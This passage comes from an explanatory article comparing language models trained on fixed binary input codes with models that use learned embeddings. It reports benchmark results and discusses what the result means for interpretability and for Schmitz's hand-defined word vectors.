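| 1.7–1.8 billion, HellaSwag | 57.8 | 51.4 to 53.3 |
| 1.7–1.8 billion, LAMBADA | 47.7 | 42.3 to 44.5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers. In HellaSwag the model chooses among four continuations of a passage, in PIQA it chooses between two solutions to a practical problem, and in LAMBADA it produces the last word of a passage.

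In the smaller models, the fixed codes did about as well as the learned table. The gap between their average perplexities over three training runs was smaller than the variation among runs. Several other benchmarks were uninformative because every version scored close to chance. The difference was clearer in the larger models, where the learned table did better on most tests, by 4 to 6 points on HellaSwag. The learned table also added about 100 million trainable parameters, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because one fixed-code model regained two thirds of them through an extra layer and still scored only 52.9 on HellaSwag. Each larger model was trained only once, and all three papers are by the same researcher, so independent replication would be valuable.

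These language models are weak by 2026 standards, but one that predicts the last word of 44% of LAMBADA passages has learned a good deal about English. It started from input vectors that distinguish words but encode no relationships between them. Learned input vectors help, but these models can work without them.

### A transparent input to an opaque system

The knowledge that "doctor" and "physician" are related must be somewhere in the learned parameters, since the codes don't contain it. Bochkov deliberately doesn't place it in any particular layer. The first learned layer can only add up shared responses to the 16 bits, and later layers combine these into something specific to each token and its context. The output layer still has a full learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, about 100 million numbers in the larger models, so the design removes word-specific learning only from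 the input.

Bochkov points out that, before training starts, anyone can write down a token's exact input and list every other token that shares a given bit. This is still true after training on 100 billion tokens, but it doesn't help explain the model's predictions. To find out why the model chose one word over another, a person would still have to interpret about 1.7 billion trained parameters. Schmitz's encoding would have the same limitation if it were used as an input layer. If the fine-tuning he suggests also adjusted the vectors, his definitions of the coordinates would stop being true after the first update.

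These language models can work with codes that have no word meanings because their billions of learned parameters can supply what the codes leave out. That would be a reasonable defence of Schmitz's vectors if they were used as an input layer, but he presents them as finished embeddings. A similarity search compares them only by cosine, which has no learned parameters, so the vectors for "doctors" and "physicians" must already be close for the search to match them.
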